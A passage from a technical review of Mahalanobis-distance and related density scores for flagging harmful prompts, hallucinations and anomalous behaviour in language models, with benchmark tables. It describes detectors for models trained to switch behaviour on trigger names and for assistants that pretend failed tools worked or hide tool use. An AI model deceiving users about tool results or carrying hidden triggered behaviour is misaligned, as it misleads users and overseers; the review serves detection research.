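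MD separated harmful examples from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.76 for the smallest of six chat models and 0.84–0.91 for the others. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples, it caught 26–64% of the harmful ones. A simple classifier trained on both safe and harmful examples had AUROCs of 0.97–0.99.

These results are much better than those for MD on sentence encoders, but the corpus was also larger and covered more sources, and the vectors came from replies instead of prompts. Chat models often refuse harmful requests, and refusals are probably rare in a corpus of safe examples. The score may therefore work partly by detecting refusals, which would do little to catch harmful requests that the model answers.

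### Harm or dataset origin

Both studies use novelty as a sign of harm. Their reference corpora contain texts that someone judged safe, so a text can be unusual either because it is harmful or because it comes from a different kind of dataset. In the toxicity tests of *Trust The Typical*, the safe items came from the same pool as the reference and the harmful items came from elsewhere. A score could do well on such a test even if it only measured how closely a text resembled that pool.

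For the over-refusal test, the paper fitted a new reference on 3,500 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that chat models often refuse by mistake. It then scored another 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The AUROC of 0.93 is good evidence that the method can separate safe from toxic prompts within one benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the method would accept the borderline safe prompts with a reference corpus of Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.

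In the specialist domains, all the new prompts were harmful. The AUROC for harmful code prompts was above 0.99, but the test had no harmless code questions from the same source, so the score may have detected code rather than harm. The performance of a plain Gaussian mixture on the encoder vectors also suggests this, as it reached only 0.62–0.73 on toxic text but 0.85 on the code prompts.

The language tests have the same gap. The reference was 30,000 OpenAssistant prompts, and all the foreign-language test prompts were harmful. The AUROC was almost identical in all 14 languages, which the paper takes as evidence that harm has a "language-agnostic geometric signature". A score that only detected that the benchmark and the reference came from different sources would give the same pattern. The paper also describes the reference as English only, although nearly half of the turns in the original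 OpenAssistant collection are in other languages.

No method did much better than chance when the safe and harmful texts both came from the hh-rlhf dataset. This was a very hard test, because the preferred and rejected replies were often nearly identical and some of the preferred ones contained profanity. The result therefore can't show how much of the methods' success elsewhere came from detecting which dataset a text came from.

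Chen and colleagues tested the problem more directly by adding harmless examples from two datasets outside their reference corpus: HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and a set of ordinary helpful conversations. Their own detector groups the reference texts into clusters and uses a small set of features to measure a text's distance to the nearest cluster. They report that the new harmless data lowered its AUROC across the six models from 0.76–0.94 to 0.27–0.75. For three models, the harmful examples tended to score lower than the harmless ones.

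Adjusting the scores within each cluster fixed this, raising the AUROC to at least 0.96. The adjustment used 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, so the detector no longer relied on safe reference texts alone. The paper does not report how MD performed on the new harmless data without such an adjustment.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states, with Alpaca as the harmless data, and tested them on Dolly and two unseen sets of harmful prompts. It concludes that the near-perfect accuracy in earlier studies was misleading because their training and test items came from the same datasets.

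### Requests that such a corpus would misjudge

Rare languages are the clearest case of false alarms. Feng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to a guard model's hidden states on safe conversations and added the resulting distance to the guard model's score. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The combined score flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none.

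Adding only 20 Swahili conversations to the reference cut the false alarms to 7.6%, and the system still caught the same share of harmful conversations. The limit (1 − p)/p helps explain why so few were enough. With no Swahili in the corpus, p is zero and the penalty for Swahili has no upper limit. This works only for kinds of text the engineer thinks to add. Leaving 20 harmful conversations in the corpus by mistake could similarly reduce alarms on harmful ones.

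Long documents and many-turn chats would probably cause false alarms too, but this is an inference from what the datasets contain. Alpaca prompts average 20 tokens, and neither Alpaca nor Dolly has multi-turn conversations. In WildChat, 41% of conversations have several turns and 3.7% have more than ten. Hidden states from Alpaca and Dolly would therefore vary little, if at all, in the directions that represent a long exchange. WildChat would be a better source for these cases.

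The evidence on code is mixed. The neighbour features flagged nearly all the harmful code prompts, but Feng and colleagues' combined score caught only 1.8% of conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code, even though their safety training data had no examples of this failure. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. An engineer can't tell whether code will look unusual without testing the model in question.

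The same score also missed most cases of deception about software tools. It detected 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant pretended a missing or failed tool had worked, and 8.5% of those in which the assistant hid its use of a tool.

The density score is also likely to miss ordinary-looking questions that the model can't answer, such as the SimpleQA questions discussed earlier. This is again an inference, because the tests of instruction data described here measured harm, not whether answers were correct. Adding more short factual questions to the reference corpus would make the unanswerable ones look more normal.

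## Task-specific sets of prompts and answers

Benchmarks of uncertainty scores usually use a much narrower reference corpus than instruction data. For each task, researchers fit a new Gaussian to the task's training split and then score the model's answers to the test questions. A high score therefore means that an answer is unlike the usual answers to that task.

The term "training split" can mislead when the model is general-purpose. The split is a sample of the dataset's task, not a record of what the model learned, and the model's developers may never have trained on it.

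### One Gaussian per task

Vashurin and colleagues follow this practice in their LM-Polygraph benchmark. They reserve 1,000 training examples per dataset, which can be a tiny share of the training split. The split for French-to-English translation, for example, has 40.8 million examples. For most datasets, they test on up to 2,000 other examples.

These tests used base models, not chat models, and prompts that the model could simply continue. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for Mistral 7B. For comparison, the last column gives the PRR when answers are ranked by the probability that the model assigned to the whole answer.

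| Task | MD | RMD | RDE | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions within a conversation (CoQA) | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| French-to-English translation | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.31 |
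| German-to-English translation | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.16 | 0.45 |

All three density scores clearly beat random rejection on the maths problems, and robust density estimation (RDE) also beat it on the exams. Most of the other PRRs are close to zero or negative. The second model, Stable LM 2 12B, gave similar results on the question-answering tasks, with PRRs of about 0.3 on the maths problems and −0.14 for MD on the trivia questions.

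Much of this is probably because each test set comes from the same dataset as its reference corpus, so it contains good and bad answers to the same task but no texts from other datasets to detect. Ren and colleagues' relative distance was likewise almost unrelated to quality among the BBC summaries.

The maths problems may be an exception because their reference solutions are long, averaging 129 tokens compared with about four for a trivia answer. A model that goes wrong in a long calculation may write text that looks unlike a normal solution, whereas a wrong name looks much like a right one. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the maths problems did so much better than the translations, which average about 33 tokens.

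The benchmark also includes HUQ-MD, which combines MD with a score based on the model's probabilities. It had an average PRR of 0.47 on the four question-answering tasks with Mistral, and Vashurin and colleagues single it out as the exception among density methods. But HUQ-MD outperformed perplexity alone on only one of the four tasks, the maths problems, where it scored 0.48 and perplexity scored 0.31.

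### Hallucinations in three chat models

Agnimo and colleagues applied the same practice to chat models. They compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, each with its own definition of a hallucination:

- In RAGTruth, the model summarizes a text, answers questions about a passage or describes structured data. Human annotators marked statements that the supplied material did not support, and one such statement makes the answer an error.
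- PreciseWikiQA consists of short factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, which the model has to answer from memory.
- LongWiki asks for long factual answers. An answer counts as an error if it contains too few supported claims or too many unsupported ones.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things. The model makes an error if it accepts that they exist.

The models were Mistral 7B Instruct and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. All three are old, but RAGTruth has human labels for their answers. A larger Llama model judged the answers to the other three tasks.

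They again used 1,000 examples per task for fitting and about 2,000 others for testing. The background corpus for RMD was one of the 1,024 files in the English part of C4. Their formula subtracts the distances without squaring them, so this version of RMD does not rank answers exactly by a likelihood ratio.

Across the 12 combinations of four tasks and three models, MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10, and RDE was in 7. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models and the range of error rates across them.

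| Task | Answers that were errors | MD | RMD | RDE | Best of the 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 57–67% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 86–93% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| LongWiki | 74–89% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 83–96% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that density scores measure how typical an answer is, and that hallucinated answers "need not be atypical in representation space" because they come from the same model as the other answers. They add that the results may also depend on the fitting data, the background corpus, the layer and the method of reducing dimensions. They advise against using density scores by default without first validating them on the target dataset.

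This explanation fits the short factual questions, where the AUROCs are close to 0.5. It can't account for the AUROC of 0.27 on RAGTruth, where hallucinated answers usually looked *more* typical than faithful ones. Reversing the MD ranking there would give an AUROC of 0.73, higher than the best of the 46 scores. But an engineer would need labelled answers to know the ranking was backwards, and reversing it would not help on PreciseWikiQA.

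### Why errors could look normal

High error rates may partly explain the reversals. In all 12 combinations, most test answers were wrong. The density scores use the answers' hidden states, and the fitting set included wrong answers. If the training splits had similar error rates, the centre of each Gaussian mostly represented wrong answers, and correct answers were atypical.

The questions about invented things are the best test of this effect, because a correct answer is a refusal, which probably differs a lot from a confident description. The rarer refusals are in the reference corpus, the more unusual they should look, and the lower the AUROC should be.

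| Model | Correct answers (refusals) | AUROC of MD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6% | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3% | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.8% | about 0.6 |

The last AUROC follows from the other two and the three-model average. The pattern is as expected, and the limit (1 − p)/p from the discussion of harmful prompts shows how large the effect could be. With refusals at 3.6% of the corpus, their difference from the other answers could add as much as 27 to the squared distance, compared with at most 5 at 16.8%. However, three models are too few to be conclusive, and they also differ in other ways.

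Answer length could contribute to the reversal on RAGTruth. An average over many tokens usually varies less than an average over a few, so long answers tend to lie closer to the centre. They also contain more hallucinations. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of the answers to 85% in the longest. Together, these tendencies would give hallucinated answers low scores. But length can't explain every result. For the same model, length predicted errors well on the questions about invented things (AUROC 0.87), and MD was not reversed there.

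The small fitting sets may also have distorted the distances. Agnimo and colleagues tested a version of HUQ-MD that averages two percentile ranks, one for perplexity and one for MD. Each rank is the share of fitting answers that score no higher than the new answer. On all four tasks, the hybrid's average AUROC equalled perplexity's to two decimal places. This would happen if nearly every test answer had a larger MD than all 1,000 fitting answers, because those test answers would all have an MD rank of 100%, and MD would add the same amount to each of their scores.

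Such a gap is expected when a corpus has fewer texts than the hidden state has dimensions. But the shortage of texts can't be the only problem, because RDE reduces the number of dimensions before fitting and still had AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.51.

Agnimo and colleagues used only one reference corpus per task, so their results can't distinguish a poor choice of corpus from a general weakness of density scores. The results also don't show whether more examples for fitting the density, another layer or a background closer to the task would have helped. A researcher could test the effect of the corpus by keeping the model, layer and number of examples fixed and switching the corpus, for example to instruction data, another task's answers or answers that had passed a check.

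### Fitting to trusted examples

A researcher can also build the fitting set from examples known to show the right behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this with models they had trained to behave in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb that was right only some of the time when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

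They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way on several tasks, including arithmetic, judging sentiment and naming the hemisphere a city is in. For each task, the trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained both kinds of prompt from the hardest quarter, with names that did not appear in the trusted set. They fitted a mean and covariance to the trusted hidden states at each layer and measured how well MD separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones.

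The average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. With Llama, MD reached 0.93 on addition and 0.94 on multiplication, averaged over layers, but only 0.51 on hemispheres. Llama had not properly learned the second behaviour on the hemisphere questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned both behaviours on sentiment and city populations, but the average over all detectors was only 0.53 and 0.49 respectively.

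These AUROCs measure something different from those in the hallucination study. Johnston and colleagues labelled each test item by the behaviour the prompt called for, whether or not the answer was wrong. For Mistral, MD separated the two behaviours slightly better when they led to the same answer (AUROC 0.83) than when they led to different answers (0.79). The distance therefore seems to detect a different way of producing the answer, or the name that triggers it, rather than the error. An ordinary hallucination may not involve a switch between behaviours.

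The experiment also shows how a narrow trusted set can make irrelevant features look suspicious. An earlier version of the datasets used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names lowered the AUROC on most tasks, often by a lot, which suggests that the MD scores had partly reflected a name missing from the trusted set.

The right answer also happened to be "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Every kind of test prompt therefore differed from the trusted set in this respect, and the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.52 for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama. The population questions had a similar imbalance, but Mistral averaged 0.91 on them, so such a shift does not always ruin detection.

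Changing the formula made less difference than changing the task. The AUROCs of MD and a nearest-neighbour method had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. A simplified form of RMD did worse than MD in early trials, so Johnston and colleagues dropped it. A method that also used the unlabelled test prompts reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. This method could suit a chat service, which continually collects unlabelled requests.

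We can't tell whether the trusted fitting set caused the better results, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. One tested ordinary chat models for hallucinations, while the other tested models fine-tuned to have two distinct behaviours. A fair comparison would fit MD once to trusted examples and once to unfiltered examples in the same model, then score the same test items with both.

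### When the task is not known in advance

In all three studies, the researchers knew the task and used the matching Gaussian. A chat service receives a request for a translation, then a question about tax, then a poem. If the interface reveals the task, for example through a "Summarize" button, the service can use the set for that task directly. Otherwise it has three main options:

- A router, such as a small classifier, reads the prompt and chooses a task set.
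- The service measures the distance to every task set and keeps the smallest.
- The engineer combines all the sets and fits one Gaussian to them.

None of the three studies tests these options, so the comparison rests on reasoning. Suppose a service handles summaries and translations, and the hidden states of its answers have two independent coordinates. Summaries have a mean of (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates. Translations have a mean of (6, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 3. A threshold of 6 again flags about 5% of a set's own answers. The table gives the squared distances of four answers to a request for a summary.

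| Answer | Correct task set | Smallest distance | Pooled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Very unusual summary (0, 4) | 16 | 16 | 4.1 |
| Full translation instead of a summary (6, 0) | 36 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half summary, half translation (3, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

With the correct task set, the service flags all three abnormal answers. Using the smallest distance misses the full translation, because it is a normal answer to a different request. The pooled set misses all three and gives the mixed answer the lowest score of all. MD had its lowest average AUROC on RAGTruth, which pools three tasks in one Gaussian, but the study does not show whether pooling was the cause.

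Routing therefore takes into account what the user asked for, which using the smallest distance ignores. However, the router can choose the wrong set. If it mistakes the request for a translation request, the ordinary summary scores 36 and the unwanted translation scores 0. Suppose the thresholds flag 5% of normal answers when the router is right. If the router is right 95% of the time and the service flags every misrouted answer, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 9.75%.

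Using the smallest distance to any task set avoids routing errors, but each added set makes the test more permissive. For example, if a bad answer's own task set would flag it but 19 other sets each had an independent 5% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one would accept it is 62%. Real task sets overlap, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Distances to different Gaussians are also hard to compare. Small fitting sets inflate the scores of new texts, so if the sets differ in size, the largest set would often give the smallest distance, whatever the request. A result from Vashurin and colleagues may show a related problem. When they grouped answers from all seven tasks by length, MD had a PRR of −0.48 for answers of 7 to 24 characters, although its lowest value on any single dataset was −0.14. If this calculation ranked answers from different tasks together, it compared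 distances to different Gaussians.

An engineer can reduce the problem by holding some answers from each task out of the fit and converting every distance into a percentile of the held-out distances for the same task. For both summaries and translations, a distance at the 99th percentile then means that 1% of normal answers to the task lie farther out. Two answers at the same percentile may still differ in how likely they are to be wrong.

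If the engineer has answers rated for quality, a calibration method that Vashurin and colleagues tested could use them to convert the tasks' scores to a more useful scale, the expected quality of an answer. The method assumes that quality falls as the score rises, so it can't correct a reversed ranking like the one on RAGTruth.

The service also needs to check each task separately. Agnimo and colleagues ranked all the uncertainty scores on every task and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. For the same model, the average agreement between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13, so a score that works well for short factual questions may be a poor choice for summaries.

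Some requests will belong to no task set. Scoring by the smallest distance to any set can give these a high score without special handling. But a router that must choose among the existing sets will assign a request for a poem to the least unsuitable one, and the poem may then get a high score even if it is good. A "none of these" option would let the service handle such requests separately, although it would have no task-specific score for them.

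## Fitting only to answers known to be correct

The task-specific sets contained unfiltered answers from the model or the dataset, including wrong ones. An engineer can instead grade the model's answers and fit the Gaussian only to the correct ones. The distance then indicates how closely a new answer resembles the model's correct answers. Without this filtering, it indicates how familiar the answer is, as Agnimo and colleagues put it.

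Suppose a single coordinate separates right answers from wrong ones. Right answers have a mean of 0, wrong answers have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the squared distance of a typical right answer and a typical wrong answer from three possible reference corpora.

| Reference corpus | Mean | Variance | Typical right answer (0) | Typical wrong answer (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
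| Unfiltered, 60% wrong | 1.8 | 3.16 | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| Unfiltered, 20% wrong | 0.6 | 2.44 | 0.15 | 2.36 |
| Right answers only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

If most answers in the corpus are wrong, wrong answers score as more typical than right ones, which may have happened in the hallucination study. Filtering out the wrong answers corrects this ranking. It also helps when the model is usually right, because wrong answers no longer inflate the variance. But filtering can't help if right and wrong answers have the same hidden states.

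### Vazhentsev and colleagues' method

Vazhentsev and colleagues use this approach instead of fitting to pretraining data. Their method needs a set of prompts and some way to grade the model's answers, such as reference answers, human annotators or another large model. It has five steps:

1. The model answers the prompts, and a quality measure grades each answer.
2. The engineer keeps the tokens of every answer whose grade is above a threshold.
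3. At each layer, the engineer computes the mean and covariance of the kept token vectors.
4. For a new answer, the program computes the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of every token at every layer, then averages over the tokens. A model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers.
5. Principal component analysis reduces these to ten numbers, and a linear regression uses them to predict how bad the answer is.

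For the datasets with short or numerical answers, they kept only answers that exactly matched the reference. For the others, they kept answers that scored above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency that runs from 0 to 1. This second group may therefore include incorrect answers.

They split the graded answers into two parts, fitting the Gaussians on one and training the regression on the other, because a Gaussian gives scores that are too low to the texts it was fitted on. After training the regression, they refitted the Gaussians on all the data.

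Using one vector per token also eases the shortage of data. A thousand answers of 100 tokens each provide 100,000 vectors instead of 1,000, although the tokens in an answer are far from independent.

The method has several variants. One subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, as in the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). This Gaussian is fitted to the tokens the model generates for prompts from another corpus. Another variant gives the regression an eleventh input, the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. A third, the hybrid, ranks answers by probability alone when the regression's score is low. When the score is high, it usually takes a weighted average of the probability and regression rankings, with the weight tuned on graded answers.

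### Results on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on summaries, long and short answers, school maths and multiple-choice exams. They fitted the method to between 2,000 and 5,000 examples from each dataset except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which provided only 408.

MD, RMD and robust density estimation had prediction rejection ratios (PRRs) near or below zero on most datasets when each answer was averaged into one vector. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, as it was in the earlier LM-Polygraph benchmark. Token-level MD did better on every dataset except SamSum, a collection of chat dialogues with summaries.

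They also compared token-level distances with and without the filter. Filtering consistently improved the PRR, with the largest gains (0.2–0.3) on TruthfulQA and the medical questions of MedQUAD. This comparison isolates the effect of the corpus because the model, layer and formula stayed the same. Filtering also leaves fewer texts for the fit, so extra data can't explain the gain.

The table gives PRRs for Llama. The quality measure is accuracy for the last two datasets and AlignScore for the others. "Distances" is the layer regression with a background subtracted. The classifier is SAPLMA, a small neural network trained to predict correctness directly from a hidden state.

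| Dataset | Answer probability | Classifier | Distances | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 0.218 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.408 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 0.096 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | −0.011 | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
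| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8k (maths problems) | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The combined score beat probability alone on eight of the eleven datasets. On trivia, probability accounts for almost all of its performance. On the exams, distances and probability seem to carry different information, since together they do far better than either alone.

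On average over all datasets and quality measures, the combined score ranked first among the 14 methods in the main comparison for both models. The hybrid came second.

These results don't show how much the filter contributed to the final scores, because Vazhentsev and colleagues measured its effect only before adding the regression. The regression often matched or beat the best single layer. Its main benefit may therefore be that the engineer doesn't have to choose a layer, a choice that would also require graded answers.

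Combining a filtered corpus with a regression can still fail. For Gemma on MedQUAD, with quality measured by ROUGE-L (word overlap with the reference answer), the regression had a PRR of −0.357 on plain MD and 0.610 with a background subtracted. The paper describes the benefit of subtraction as consistent, but that fits Llama, where 12 of 16 results improved, better than Gemma, where 8 of 16 did.

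A chat-model test of the distances without the regression gave less favourable results. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, used the token-level RMD score as a baseline on Gemma 3 4B Instruct. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.58 on five of six datasets and 0.69 on the sixth, a set of commonsense questions. Perplexity did better on all six. These results are a warning about using the distances on their own, but they don't test the full method, and the choice of layer and filter can change such results considerably.

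The full method has been tested only once on a chat model, and for a different task. Vazhentsev and colleagues used it to find false claims within long answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. The distance regression had an AUROC of 0.647, only slightly better than the probability of the claim (0.620). A more refined probability measure reached 0.716, and combining that measure with the distances gave 0.750.

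### The threshold and the number of examples

Vazhentsev and colleagues varied the threshold for including answers in the corpus and found that it made little difference on most datasets. On MedQUAD, however, 0.3 was clearly better than the alternatives. A threshold of 0.1 let in incorrect answers, and 0.8 excluded some correct ones.

However, they ran this test on the two scores that also use the regression and answer probability. If a poor threshold made the distances less informative, the regression could give them less weight, and the answer probability could make up for some of the loss. The threshold will probably matter more to an engineer who uses the distances alone.

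Keeping only correct answers may also change what the corpus represents. The highest-graded answers probably come disproportionately from easy questions. A strict filter could then make a good answer to a hard question look unusual because the corpus contains few such answers.

On all datasets except SamSum and MedQUAD, the method did only slightly worse with 200–500 examples than with 2,000–5,000. With fewer than 200 examples, both combined scores still clearly beat answer probability on MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU.

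Grading a few hundred answers is feasible for one task with a clear standard of correctness. A general chat service would also have to grade poems, advice and open-ended explanations. If it used another model to grade them, that model's errors would affect which answers count as successes.

### Tasks missing from the corpus

A chat service also receives requests unlike any it has graded. Vazhentsev and colleagues simulated this by leaving out one dataset at a time and training on 400 examples from each of the others. The table shows the PRRs for Llama when the method was trained on the test dataset's own training examples and when that dataset was left out.

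| Test dataset | Answer probability | Distances and probability: own data | Missing | Hybrid: own data | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

The regression with answer probability lost about two thirds of its PRR on TruthfulQA and fell well below probability alone. The hybrid ranked best on average. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, it scored nearly the same as probability, which suggests that the distances added little there. On MMLU, it did much better than probability, and better than it had when trained on MMLU's own examples.

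The test replaced both the reference corpus and the examples that trained the regression. The drop on TruthfulQA could mean that correct answers from other tasks are a poor reference for its questions, or that the regression had learned the wrong weights. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the regression trained on the other datasets and add correct TruthfulQA answers only to the data used to fit the Gaussians.

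An independent retest by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, gave less encouraging results. They used the same two models and trained every method on 1,800 examples, either leaving out one dataset or using only a single dataset from a different task. The table gives PRRs averaged over three short-answer datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA).

| Score | Llama: own data | Left out | One other task | Gemma: own data | Left out | One other task |
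|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Distances | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Distances and probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Hybrid | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Classifier, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

When the test dataset was left out of training, every method in the table did worse than answer probability, which needs no training. A version of the hybrid without a background did slightly better than probability for Llama (0.59), but not for Gemma (0.59 against 0.64). For long answers, leaving out the dataset brought every trained method close to chance, with PRRs between −0.15 and 0.05, and answer probability did not help either.

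Stacey and colleagues also examined why the methods failed. A simple linear model trained on each dataset separately could still find information about correctness in the hidden states, but the relationship between hidden states and correctness seemed to change between datasets. If so, correct answers from ten tasks may be a poor reference for judging answers on an eleventh.

Their own method uses MD only to measure how far an answer lies from the training examples. It relies on the classifier when the answer is close and shifts towards answer probability as the distance grows. On short answers, with the dataset left out of training, its PRR was 0.61 for both models. When the training data came from one other task, it matched answer probability exactly. A novelty score seems better suited to deciding how much to rely on the classifier than to predicting correctness. The method doesn't extend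 to long answers, because probability is a poor fallback there.

### Is this just a correctness classifier?

A density score is supposed to detect unfamiliar answers without examples of failure. If fitting it requires graded answers, an engineer could reasonably ask why they shouldn't train a classifier on the grades instead.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, the filtered distance on its own contains no information about where wrong answers lie. It uses grades only to select the answers in the corpus. Suppose all the wrong answers collected so far differ from the right ones in one direction. A classifier can learn to use only that direction, and it will then miss a new kind of error that differs in another. The filtered distance responds to differences in both directions, although it also penalizes a good answer written in an unusual way.

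The objection is correct about the full method of Vazhentsev and colleagues. They train a regression on good and bad answers to predict quality from distances, which makes it a correctness predictor. The regression has far fewer inputs than a classifier that takes thousands of coordinates, so it may be less likely to learn quirks of the training datasets.

The evidence that this helps is mixed. In the leave-one-out test by Vazhentsev and colleagues, the classifier had a PRR of at most 0.13 on each of the five datasets in the table above, much worse than the hybrid. In the retest, a classifier on a middle layer did better than the distances alone for both models. Stacey and colleagues found that the layer mattered a lot. For Llama with the dataset left out, the same classifier had a PRR of 0.46 on a middle layer and 0.26 on the top one.

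An engineer who has several hundred graded answers should therefore compare the distances with a well-built classifier and with answer probability. If the distances don't improve on those two, the choice of reference corpus hardly matters for predicting errors on that task.

### Correct solutions to a single problem

Filtering works quite well when the corpus is extremely narrow. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model that can solve a problem still solves it after the names and numbers change. One template is a problem about how long someone takes to peel and fry a given quantity of food. The cook, the food and the speeds vary, but the solution steps stay the same.

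Each template had its own Gaussian, fitted to 200 of the model's correct solutions, with each solution represented by its average hidden state at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The Gaussian was then used to score the model's solutions to other variants of that template. The tests covered 100 templates from each of three datasets, with 1,000 variants per template. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model.

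| Score | School maths | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD from correct solutions | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Edit distance from the closest correct solution | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest correct solution | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity of the solution | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Edit distance is the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one solution into another, scaled here to between 0 and 1. It uses no hidden states, yet it did nearly as well as MD. Correct solutions to a single template share most of their wording, so an error often shows in the text. MD's success therefore seems to come mostly from the narrow corpus, and the hidden states add only 0.02–0.04.

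Mondorf and colleagues did not test an unfiltered corpus, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from keeping only correct solutions. For a template the model usually solves, the filtered and unfiltered corpora would be nearly the same.

They also used the distance to search for variants that the model would get wrong. The search started from one variant, changed one name or number at a time, and kept the variants whose solutions had the largest distances. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the median accuracy on the kept variants fell to zero after six rounds. Large distances therefore still indicated errors when the search pushed them to extremes, which is a demanding test.

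A large distance did not always mean a wrong answer. Among the 5% of school maths variants with the largest distances, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 11% and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 42%. Evidently, the stronger model could often reach the right answer in an unusual way.

The method suits a service that handles the same calculation thousands of times, such as one on a tax form. For an open-ended chat service, the engineer would need 200 correct solutions to nearly every question users might ask.

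### Adding a corpus of wrong answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, also use the wrong answers. Their method, PALE, avoids manual grading by having another language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude, write a truthful and a deliberately false answer to each question. A verification step removes poor examples. PALE then runs the model under test on both sets of answers and fits one Gaussian to each set of hidden states, keeping only the five directions with the most variance.

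The score compares the two distances. In the convention used here, where higher means more suspicious, it is

score(h) = MD_true(h) − MD_false(h)

Li and colleagues define the score with the opposite sign but still interpret high values as signs of hallucination. This interpretation contradicts their formula, which would give a low score to an answer close to the false set because its MD_false is small.

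PALE is RMD with false answers instead of web text as the background. It is therefore a likelihood ratio between two labelled classes, which makes it a correctness classifier. The true and false answers share the same questions and author, so differences in subject or general style should largely cancel, which solves one problem with using C4 as the background.

On TruthfulQA, using both truthful and false answers improved the AUROC by an average of 11.7% over the truthful answers alone and 39.0% over the false answers alone. The truthful answers were more useful, but fitting only to them left out information that the false answers supplied. PALE also did better than a directly trained classifier on all four of its datasets. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, it averaged about 72%.

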